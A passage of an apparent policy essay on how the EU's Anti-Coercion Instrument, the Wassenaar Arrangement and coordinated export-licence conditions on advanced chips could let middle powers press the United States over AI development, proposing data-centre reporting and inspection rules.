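2. The member governments decide by qualified majority whether this is coercion. That normally takes 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no country has a veto.
3. The Commission tries to settle the dispute through talks.
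4. If the talks fail, the Commission can impose tariffs, restrict trade in goods and services, or limit access to public contracts and financial markets, under the supervision of the member states.

If the United States put tariffs on Dutch goods to make the Dutch government issue an export licence, the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument to restrict American companies' sales in its market of 450 million people. But the instrument is only for responding to coercion, so the EU could not use it to punish an American company for its AI research. It also does not cover threats to withdraw troops, and it does not protect Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which are not in the EU.

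The EU has also been reluctant to use it. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, including the Netherlands, Germany, France and Britain. French President Emmanuel Macron called on the EU to use the instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days, after talks with the head of NATO, so it is hard to tell whether the prospect of European retaliation made any difference.

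The main international body for export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 countries use to coordinate lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and the United States are members, while China and Taiwan are not. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, but joint decisions require consensus, so the United States could veto any new control that middle powers wanted to direct against it. The founding document also says that the arrangement will not target any state or group of states.

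The consensus rule has become a serious obstacle since Russia, another member, invaded Ukraine in 2022 and its relations with the other members broke down. Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Japan introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology without waiting for Russia to agree, and in 2025 the EU added such items to its common list of controlled exports.

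The chokepoint states could use the same method without a treaty or a population threshold. Each could attach the same condition to its own licences, such as requiring buyers of advanced chips or machines to report where they install them and allow inspections of the largest data centres. Taiwan could take part despite its diplomatic position. The United States would object less to a reporting rule than to an embargo, and each government could return to ordinary licensing if the others dropped out. The rule would show whether these governments could agree on a condition and keep to it under pressure, though it would not stop anyone from building ASI.
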